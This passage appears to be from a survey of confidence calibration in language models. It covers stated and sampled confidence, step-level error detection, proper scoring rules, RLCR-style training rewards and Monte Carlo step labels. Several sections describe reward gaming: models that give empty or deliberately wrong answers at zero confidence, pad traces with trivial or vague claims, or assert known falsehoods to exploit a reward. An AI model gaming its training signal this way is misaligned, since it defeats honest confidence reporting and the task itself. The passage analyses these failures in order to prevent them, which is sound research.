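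*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for final answers. It defines confidence before reasoning as P(correct | question) and confidence after reasoning as P(correct | question, trace, answer). If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.6 on every attempt. After reasoning, it should be higher for the six successes and lower for the four failures. In the terms used for steps, confidence before reasoning is prefix success for an empty trace.

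Researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. They trained the first number to match the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second to match whether the particular attempt was correct. On questions unlike its training problems, the 7B model raised its confidence after reasoning by an average of only 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by only 3.6 points when it was wrong.

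Swapping the two training targets worsened the calibration of the later confidence for both models on all three outside question sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 30B model's ECE was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with matched ones. On problems like those in training, however, the 7B model did slightly better with swapped targets (0.024) than with matched ones (0.028).

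On those same problems, a 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 but an area under the ROC curve of 0.508. Its confidence matched its average success rate but gave almost no clue to which answers were wrong. Finlay and colleagues did not ask about individual steps, but the same distinction applies to them, since asking a model whether its next line will be right is different from asking whether the line it just wrote is right.

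### Five methods on 1,000 questions

Ishii and colleagues made the most direct comparison of readouts for separate claims. They used 1,000 questions from the Japanese benchmark with the Kurosawa example and had GPT-4.1 match the models' triplets to the annotated evidence. One of the researchers checked 100 responses per model and agreed with 93% to 95% of GPT-4.1's judgements. The table gives the ECE of the triplet confidences before any rescaling.

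| Method | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.095 | 0.140 | not available | not available |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| Stated number | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.316 | 0.508 |
| Stated number after written reasoning | 0.305 | 0.346 | 0.295 | 0.500 |
| Stated phrase | 0.288 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.491 |

Stated confidence, whether in numbers or words, was the worst calibrated for every model. Phi-4 got 46% of its triplets right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.508 is about what it would have been if the model had stated 0.97 every time. Sampling was much better calibrated for all four models. Token probability was better than sampling for GPT-4.1-mini but not for GPT-4.1-nano. On 300 English questions, ECE for three models was 0.108 to 0.163 with sampling and 0.212 to 0.564 with stated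 numbers.

With labels, much of the error is easy to remove. The researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number T:

p′ = σ(log(p / (1 − p)) / T)

With T = 2, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75. Choosing T to minimize the ECE reduced it from 0.297 to 0.125 for GPT-4.1-mini's stated numbers and from 0.288 to 0.054 for its phrases. Phi-4's stated numbers were still poorly calibrated after scaling, with an ECE of 0.326. Choosing T requires some labelled claims, and scaling doesn't change discrimination.

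The researchers also tried to detect correct answers with wrong evidence. They scored each response by its lowest triplet confidence, since one false triplet makes the evidence wrong. With sampling, the area under the ROC curve was 0.74 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.84 for Phi-4. Scoring the separate claims worked better than using confidence in the answer, which gave 0.59, 0.53 and 0.65.

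Good calibration didn't guarantee good detection. For GPT-4.1-mini, token probability had the lowest ECE but an area of 0.54 on this task, barely better than guessing. The model's stated confidences were badly calibrated but reached 0.73, almost as high as sampling, with a small fraction of the compute. They would be good enough for choosing which of this model's evidence to check first. For Phi-4, stated confidences reached only 0.62.

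Sampling also failed in some cases. The researchers examined 90 false triplets that had appeared in all ten samples and therefore had a confidence of 1. About half contained a number close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871. In another 38%, the model had confused similar names or items of the same kind. The researchers also examined 90 true triplets with low confidence. In some of these, the model had only expressed the same fact in different ways.

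### Wording and internal confidence

People who read a trace usually see no numbers. They see "clearly", "maybe" or "wait", and may take these words as signs of how sure the model is. Gani and colleagues tested whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence, using seven models and five datasets that covered mathematics, science, law, expert questions and multi-step stories. Only two of the models were run on all five. A judge model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared this rating D with an internal confidence C:

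faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

They estimated C in three ways: DeepConf, resampling from the prefix, and a method called Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC). RCC weights a step's token probabilities using hidden states to get a local score qᵢ, then mixes it with the running score from earlier steps:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

If δ is 0.5 and the running score is 0.9, a doubtful step with a local score of 0.2 gets 0.55. The next step, with a local score of 0.9, gets only 0.73. The method carries doubt from one step to the next, which makes sense if the steps depend on each other but makes the error harder to locate.

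These are the averages for the two models tested on all five datasets:

| Model | Decisiveness of wording | RCC | DeepConf | Resampling | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 59% |

Even which model ranks as more confident depends on the estimator. DeepSeek-R1-8B scores higher with DeepConf, while QwQ-32B scores higher with RCC and resampling. The absolute gaps are less meaningful because dividing by 8 in DeepConf is a convention, and another divisor would give different faithfulness scores.

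Rank correlations avoid that problem. Across steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation with internal confidence of 0.45 when confidence was estimated by DeepConf, 0.21 by RCC and 0.16 by resampling. Across whole traces, the correlation was 0.63 with DeepConf and 0.10 with resampling. Decisiveness therefore tracks DeepConf's estimate, which is based on token probabilities, moderately well and the other two poorly.

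Hesitant language can also be a matter of style. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the trained version expressed much more doubt, with decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence as measured by DeepConf rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompting reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully had almost no effect on how well their wording matched their confidence on average.

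Wording that perfectly matches a model's internal confidence can still be miscalibrated. Suppose the model's internal confidence is 0.9 for a group of claims, of which 70% are true. If it states 0.9, it is faithful to its internal confidence but overconfident. To be calibrated, it would have to state 0.7, which would be unfaithful. The model can be both faithful and calibrated only when its internal confidence is calibrated.

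Faithfulness can be measured without labels, because both D and C come from the model's outputs and internal values. For the same reason, measuring it can't reveal a false belief that the model states as confidently as it holds.

### Methods built for steps

Most readouts were first used to judge whole answers, and several research groups have tested how well they find bad steps. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen3-8B and also trained "uncertainty heads", small networks with fewer than 10 million parameters. Each head takes as input the model's attention to the previous one to three tokens and its scores for the most likely next tokens. It processes these through a few layers, averages the results over the step and outputs a judgement.

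The training set had about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps. The labelling model was given the correct final answer in these experiments, although the paper presents the method as not needing verifiable final answers.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding incorrect steps. Random guessing scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong.

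| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Probability of the step's text | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Asking whether the step is true and reading the probability of "True" | 0.132 | 0.404 |
| Variety of meaning among ten resampled steps | 0.182 | 0.409 |
| Process reward model with 7 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.461 | 0.618 |
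| Uncertainty head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.441 | 0.617 |

The methods that need no training were only slightly better than guessing. The heads did far better. They came close to a reward model more than 700 times their size and beat it on subjects outside their training data. Training on the model's own labels worked about as well as training on DeepSeek-R1's. However, Ni and colleagues measured only how well the methods rank steps, not whether their scores are calibrated. The test labels also came from DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with people on 87% to 99% of the steps, depending on the dataset.

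*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found similarly weak signals. Its AutoMeco framework compares six untrained readouts on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four use token probabilities and two use changes in hidden states between layers. Most areas under the ROC curve were between 0.5 and 0.7, and they fell as the problems got harder. The entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities had an area of 0.61 on grade-school problems and 0.53 on the hardest set. But a process reward model supplied the labels for which steps were correct, so a low figure could reflect a poor readout or the reward model's mistakes.

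Ma and colleagues also propose a correction that adds a discounted share of the later steps' scores to each step. It improved the area in 68.5% of their 54 comparisons. The adjusted scores in a trace add up to 1, so the scores in a 20-step trace average 0.05 even if every step is correct. The scores can therefore rank the steps within a trace but can't serve as probabilities.

The results here are weak, whereas Ishii and colleagues got useful results from sampling. One likely reason is that the claims were of different kinds. A model that has only partly learned a date may give different dates across samples, but a model that has misread an equation may repeat the resulting algebra in every sample.

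Probes can't be used on closed models, but Stepwise Confidence Attribution, the method in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, needs only the text of several traces. It gives high confidence to steps that fit a pattern shared by correct solutions and low confidence to those that don't. One version measures this consistency directly, and another represents the solutions as graphs and learns which parts matter. Using the step scores to guide self-correction raised the success rate by up to 13.5% compared with feedback on the answer alone. But the method has to know which solutions are correct, and it might give low confidence to a step that is valid but unusual.

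*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and Hong, 2026) instead trains a predictor on the model's internal signs of whether each step is true. It uses the predictor's scores during generation to keep the most plausible of several partial traces. This gave more accurate answers than majority voting or a search guided by a process reward model. Like the tests of uncertainty heads, this result concerns discrimination, not calibration.

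### Does longer reasoning improve confidence?

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same four base models. They gave the models six sets of 1,000 questions and asked for their confidence in each final answer. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every calibration and discrimination measure. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had a lower ECE than the ordinary version (0.042 compared with 0.129), although their accuracy was almost the same (73% and 72%).

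To see how confidence developed, the researchers cut traces off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily on general-knowledge questions, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. The researchers then edited complete traces from the Qwen-based model. Removing alternatives and backtracking raised the model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, compared with 0.063 when they removed only the passage in which it assessed its own confidence, so most of the benefit came from exploring the question.

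Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can inflate confidence. In their theory, a model commits to an answer early and then writes text that supports it, so its confidence grows whether or not the answer is right. The theory assumes that later reasoning never changes the initial answer, but backtracking can change it, and they acknowledge that real models can revise their answers.

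The experiment put 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B, asking for no reasoning or for light, medium or heavy reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with heavy reasoning. Average confidence also rose, from about 95% to 98%, but because accuracy rose more, overconfidence fell from 49 percentage points to 25.

Hiremath and Hiremath report the highest ECE with light reasoning and take this as partial support for their theory. But their ECE figures can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, and with heavy reasoning they report an ECE of 0.015 and a difference of 0.245. Only 42% of the replies in the whole study were usable, and models may have failed to give a usable number more often when they were unsure.

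The two studies also differed in design. Yoon and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, and measured confidence at several points in the same trace. Hiremath and Hiremath used an ordinary chat model, requested a new response at each length, and chose questions designed to mislead it. A short explanation from such a model could well make a tempting wrong answer look better supported, but their data are too weak to establish this.

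The evidence for better calibration is much stronger, though it doesn't show that length is the cause. When Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their traces, calibration did not reliably improve further. Both studies measured only confidence in the final answer. A model could become better calibrated about its answers while still assigning 0.95 confidence to a false date near the start of the trace.

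## Rewarding honest confidence when the truth can be checked

Asking a model to reason for longer or to state its confidence differently leaves much of its miscalibration in place. Training can change a model's stated confidence, but it requires a score that the model can't improve by exaggerating or hedging. Such scores have existed for checkable claims since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier published his for weather forecasts.

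### Why the honest report scores best

Suppose that a claim has a probability p of being true, as far as the model can tell, and that the model reports q. Under the Brier score, the model's expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p. If p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.25 for a report of 0.9. A proper scoring rule is one for which the honest report is optimal.

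Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. With absolute error in place of squared error, a model with p = 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, so it minimizes that loss by reporting q = 1.

The logarithmic rule is proper. Its loss is −ln q for a true claim and −ln(1 − q) for a false one, so the slope of the expected loss is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule does. When a false claim is given 0.99, the loss is 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, whose loss has no upper limit.

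Every proper rule corresponds to a convex function, whose graph never falls below any of its tangents. If G(p) is the reward expected by an honest reporter who gives the claim probability p, then the reward for reporting q is G(q) + G′(q)(a − q), where a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The expected reward for reporting q is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q, which never exceeds G(p) and equals it when q = p. Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier rule with its sign reversed, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic rule. The statistician Leonard Savage worked out representations of this kind in 1971.

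All these rewards depend on the outcome a. Methods for unlabelled claims also try to guarantee that honesty earns the most, but they base the reward on something other than a.

### Paying for correct answers too

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

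reward = a − (q − a)²

If a model has a probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward by starting with a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a withheld answer earns 2t − 1. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives the RLCR reward, 2qa − q². RLCR thus trains a model for users with every degree of tolerance for error. Wu and colleagues first tried putting a particular t in the prompt and penalizing wrong answers accordingly, but the model's refusal rate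 hardly changed with t.

With the logarithmic loss in place of the squared error, a model can get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If it honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. It would get 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under four reward functions.

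| Chance of success | Brier score only | RLCR | RLCR with squared error doubled | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A negative number means the model would do better to fail on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this can happen. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the scheme is proper, an honest model's expected reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest when p is near zero. Trying is therefore always better than giving up if a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets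 this condition, since both earn 0. With the logarithmic loss, f falls without limit near zero, and the model does better to give up whenever p is below about 0.65.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the models on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other question sets.

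| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Area under ROC curve | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still too large for the confidence scores to be reliable. This matters for reasoning steps because the steps that most need a confidence score have no labels and may differ from any the model was trained on. Wu and colleagues found the same limit when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its calibration error on obscure factual questions fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and it answered only 6% of those questions correctly.

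In mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost unchanged accuracy. A separate classifier had the same ECE and discriminated better, with an area under the curve of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR, but it requires running a second model. Most of RLCR's benefit on HotpotQA came from the reward itself. Only prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty gave an ECE of 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

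Training also failed in ways the algebra implies. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded only its Brier score. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated when the answers are always wrong. In a guessing game with five options and little evidence, the logarithmic version of RLCR made the model give an invalid answer nearly every time, while the ordinary version guessed right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and reached 59.5% accuracy.

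Tan and colleagues did find the problem on realistic questions, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the model trained only for correctness answered 63% of easy questions, 43% of medium ones and 21% of hard ones. These figures fell to 53%, 23% and 10% with the squared error doubled, and to 20%, 6% and 2% with the logarithmic loss. The relative drop was largest on hard questions, where success is least likely and giving up raises the reward most. Both rewards drove accuracy to about zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but did almost no harm on unmodified HotpotQA. RLCR stayed close to the correctness-only model throughout.

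Reducing the weight of the logarithmic loss to 1/ln 202, about 0.19, prevented the damage in these experiments. With this weight, the model can benefit from giving up only when its chance of success is very low. Tan and colleagues propose limiting confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203 to remove that case too.

### When the model chooses its own claims

A model chooses most of the claims in its reasoning trace, whereas someone else sets the question its final answer responds to. Rewarding calibrated claims in the trace therefore also influences which claims the model makes.

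A model trained to minimize the Brier loss on its claims learns to make only safe ones. An honest report of confidence p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for a trivial claim held at 0.99 and 0.24 for a useful claim held at 0.6. If training averages the loss over a reasoning trace, the model can reduce it from 0.24 to about 0.03 by adding nine trivial claims to the useful one. If training sums the losses instead, every claim adds to the total, so the model does best to claim nothing.

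RLCR's correctness term strengthens the incentive to make trivial claims. The expected reward for each claim is p², so the trivial claim earns 0.98 and the useful one 0.36, and the trivial claim's advantage grows from 0.23 to 0.62. Damani and colleagues' guarantee is correct, but it applies to choosing between answers to the same question, not to choosing between a hard lemma and "2 + 2 = 4".

Vague claims have the same advantage. The confidence-scoring guidelines in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) require a statement to get at least as much confidence as any statement that implies it. A model that gives 0.3 to "Kurosawa first won in 1980" might give 0.9 to "Kurosawa first won before 1994", which lowers its expected loss from 0.21 to 0.09. The vaguer claim would still be enough to tell whether he won before Tarantino, so the change is an improvement here. "Kurosawa won in the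 twentieth century" would score even better, but it wouldn't answer that question.

The simplest remedy is to settle the claims before scoring them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each sentence of a long answer. In one of their two test settings, the model receives a finished text and only adds the numbers, so it can't gain by writing safer sentences. One of their training methods also uses a fixed text. It shows the model two copies, one with confidences that match a fact-checker's ratings and one with other values chosen at random, and trains it to prefer the first. The fact-checker is also a model, and its mistakes become part of the training signal.

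Training can also apply the calibration reward only to the words that express confidence, without constraining the rest of the text. Damani and colleagues tried this on final answers, starting from the correctness-trained model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the area under the ROC curve was only 0.53, barely better than guessing.

A second remedy is to reward informative claims. Zhang and colleagues do this in the version of their training in which the model writes its own sentences, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) aims for claims that are both correct and comprehensive. In the example above, the informativeness reward must exceed 0.23 per claim if the rest of the training reward is the Brier score, and 0.62 if the rest is RLCR's reward. This remedy also needs a judge of what is informative, and a model may learn to write claims the judge rates highly instead of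 making progress on the problem.

Another possibility is to score each claim against a base rate b, the probability that someone would give it without seeing the model's reasoning. The reward is the reduction in squared error, (b − a)² − (q − a)². Since the model's report doesn't affect b, honesty is still optimal, and an honest model's expected reward is (b − p)². A trivial claim with b = p = 0.99 earns nothing, while a claim whose probability the reasoning raises from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.09 on average. Weather forecasters use a similar comparison, called a skill score.

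But a model can exploit this reward by writing claims it knows are false. For example, somebody who looks only at the last digit of 91 might give "91 is prime" a probability of 0.42. A model that knows 91 = 7 × 13 could write the claim anyway, give it a confidence of 0 and expect a reward of 0.18. If the base rate is coarse, a model can also exploit it by choosing the easiest claims in each category. Scoring against a base rate therefore works best when somebody else chooses the claims, but then the Brier score alone would already encourage honesty.

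### A handful of numbers

A proper reward is highest on average when a model states the right confidence, but training may not teach the model to do so. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effective number of confidence levels that models based on Qwen3-8B use. This number is 2 if a model says 0.9 half the time and 0.95 the other half. It was in single digits for the untrained model, for a model trained only on correctness, and for models trained with RLCR or another calibration reward. In mathematics, the RLCR model's confidences gave only 15 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept.

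Random variation in the stated confidence also increases expected error. If the right confidence is 0.7 and the model reports 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its expected squared error rises by the variance of its reports, 0.01. Training can remove this added error by making the model always report the same number in the same situation, but that doesn't explain why it reports the same number in different situations.

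Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace this to the model's habits before reinforcement learning, which they call its confidence prior. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers usually got high numbers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model tries. If πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, the expected push on that value's score in the model is

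πᵢ × (reward for value i − average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right and the model nearly always gives its confidence as 0.95. Giving 0.3 instead would increase the expected reward by 0.42. But if the model gives 0.3 one time in a thousand, training pushes it toward that value with a strength of only about 0.0004, compared with 0.07 if it gives 0.3 one time in five.

During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but discrimination did not improve, because the model mostly moved probability among a few high confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

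Damani and colleagues, by contrast, report that RLCR's confidences on HotpotQA covered the full range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8. Part of the difference may come from their training questions. Most lacked necessary evidence, so training often rewarded low confidence. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because Damani and colleagues grouped confidences into broad bins. A model with only nine confidence levels, the round numbers from 0.1 to 0.9, would fill nearly all of those bins.

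A model's reported confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0, so answering had a positive expected score only when confidence was above two-thirds. The model gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but it passed in 26.8% of those cases. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts shifted confidence enough to change decisions based on a threshold.

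Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to state a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced each stated confidence with the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). They then selected the same number of examples for each resulting value, and trained the model to imitate the confidence in all of them but the reasoning only in correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model reduced the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 in other subjects. Accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points in both.

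### Training the probabilities behind the number

RLCR learns from one sampled number at a time. But at the moment a model states its confidence, it has a probability for every number it could state, and training can use all of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a token-level version of the Brier score. If πᵢ is the model's probability of writing i percent, the loss is

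π₀(a − 0)² + π₁(a − 0.01)² + … + π₁₀₀(a − 1)²

The loss is the average squared error over all the confidence levels the model might have stated, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error of a stated confidence is its squared distance from p plus the constant p(1 − p). The loss is therefore smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to p, which is 67% for p = 0.667. The method needs only a record of whether each answer was right.

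Training on HotpotQA lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on that dataset from 0.480 to 0.041, and its average ECE over five question sets from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell much less, from 0.378 to 0.287, and its ECE on grade-school mathematics did not change. The loss removes the randomness of sampling, but its gradient contains the same factor πᵢ that Wang and colleagues identified, so a number the model is very unlikely to produce still gets only a small update. This may limit the method for models that strongly favor certain numbers.

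Fan and colleagues avoid numerals altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At a fixed place after the answer, it compares the model's raw scores z for the two tokens:

c = σ(z_high − z_low)

A difference of 2 gives a confidence c of 0.88. This confidence can vary continuously, and because computing it involves no sampling, training can adjust it directly to reduce the squared error (c − t)², where t is the target. Fan and colleagues set t to the average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate of eight attempts at the same question. If four of the eight are right, the target is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one.

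In a mathematics comparison on Qwen3-8B, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.933, compared with 0.167 and 0.837 for RLCR. It also offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Training the two tokens only through a reward gave an ECE of 0.262, so the direct training was essential. A small separate predictor attached to a model trained for correctness was simpler and came close to CREDO in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106. The gap was larger in programming, where CREDO had an ECE of 0.052 and the predictor had 0.125.

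CREDO's averaged target doesn't fully reward honest confidence. If the model succeeds on half its attempts at a question but can tell for certain that this attempt is right, the best confidence under CREDO's loss is 0.78 instead of 1. The target mixes the chance of solving the question with the chance that this particular answer is right. CALIBER trains these two quantities separately. Fan and colleagues accept this bias because the averaged target is less noisy.

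ConfTuner and CREDO could both read out a confidence after every step. If each step had a true-or-false label, ConfTuner's loss would apply unchanged. CREDO's target would have to change because it includes a success rate over eight attempts, and those attempts rarely have a step in common.

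## Using a known final answer to judge the steps

Separate attempts at a question rarely share a step, but a researcher can create attempts that do by cutting a trace after that step and having a model continue from there several times. The step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. These Monte Carlo labels are much cheaper than human annotation because a program can generate them all, using one stored answer per question to label every step of every trace. They estimate prefix success, the chance that a particular model will finish correctly from that point, and most of their problems come from treating this as the probability that the step is true.

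### Eight continuations from one step

If Z of K continuations reach the right answer, the label is Z/K. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true probability that a continuation from the prefix reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.75 and the standard error is about √(0.75 × 0.25/8) = 0.15, so the true value could easily be 0.5 or 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 continuations.

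Even eight continuations per step take a lot of compute for a long trace. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution already needs 80 continuations. A trace of 5,000 sentences would need 40,000.

The noise does less harm in training than one might expect. If a model reports q and training scores it by squared error against the label, the expected loss is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/K

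The second term doesn't depend on q, so the best report is still the true prefix success, even with a single continuation per step.

Many researchers use a cruder label, marking a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With K continuations, a step with prefix success p is marked correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the earlier trace that miscopied 2/5 as 3/5, prefix success after the mistake was 0.40. The share of successes would average 0.40, but the cruder rule would mark the false step correct 64% of the time with two continuations and 98% of the time with eight, so more sampling makes the label worse for this step.

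### False steps that succeed and true steps that fail

A false step gets a high label when the model recovers from it, and a true step gets a low label when the rest of the problem is too hard. How often this happens depends on the model. Suppose 90% of continuations succeed after a true step and 30% after a false one. A success is then three times as likely after a true step as after a false one, so it is useful evidence that the step is true. For a stronger model that repairs most mistakes, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and a success would be very weak evidence. For a weak model on a hard problem, they might be 5% and 1%, and nearly every step would get a low label.

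Ding and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Monte Carlo labels from four small models with the human marks in ProcessBench. They treated the first step from which all eight continuations failed as the apparent first error. When this step came before the real error, the question was usually one that the model rarely solved. For the more capable Qwen model, apparent errors that came too late were concentrated among questions it usually solved, while for a Llama model they were spread more evenly.

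Using a larger model doesn't make the labels reliable. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen models with human labels from PRM800K. Each model's labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, slightly below the models with 1.5 billion.

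To catch false steps that still lead to the correct answer, Xie and colleagues had another language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step. If it did, they counted the continuation as a failure. In the fraction example, a continuation that tried x = 5, saw that it gave 5/8 and went back to 2/5 would no longer support the miscopied equation. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%, which still left about three in ten steps mislabeled.

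When a correct step is followed by a failure, its label is harder to correct, because the failure gives no sign that the step was sound. To fix such labels, Xie and colleagues trained a process reward model on the labels, replaced any label that differed greatly from the model's own score, and trained again. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on the raw labels scored 30.4. The check for revisions raised this to 44.3, and the relabelling raised it to 57.4. But the method assumes that a strong disagreement means the label is wrong, so if the reward model is confidently mistaken about some kind of step, the method will replace correct labels with the model's errors.

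Ding and colleagues instead divide the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a question 40% of the time and still succeeds 40% of the time after a step, the step gets a label of 1. This removes much of the penalty for hard questions and makes labels from weak and strong models more comparable. But a label of 0.5 now means that the step halved the model's chance of success, not that the step has an even chance of being true.

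*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a target closer to truth than prefix success, which is whether the prefix contains an error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the probability of an error can't fall along the trace, whereas the probability of success can fall and then recover. A wrong final answer implies an error somewhere in the trace, but the trace can also contain errors when the final answer is right.

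### Reward models that expect too much success

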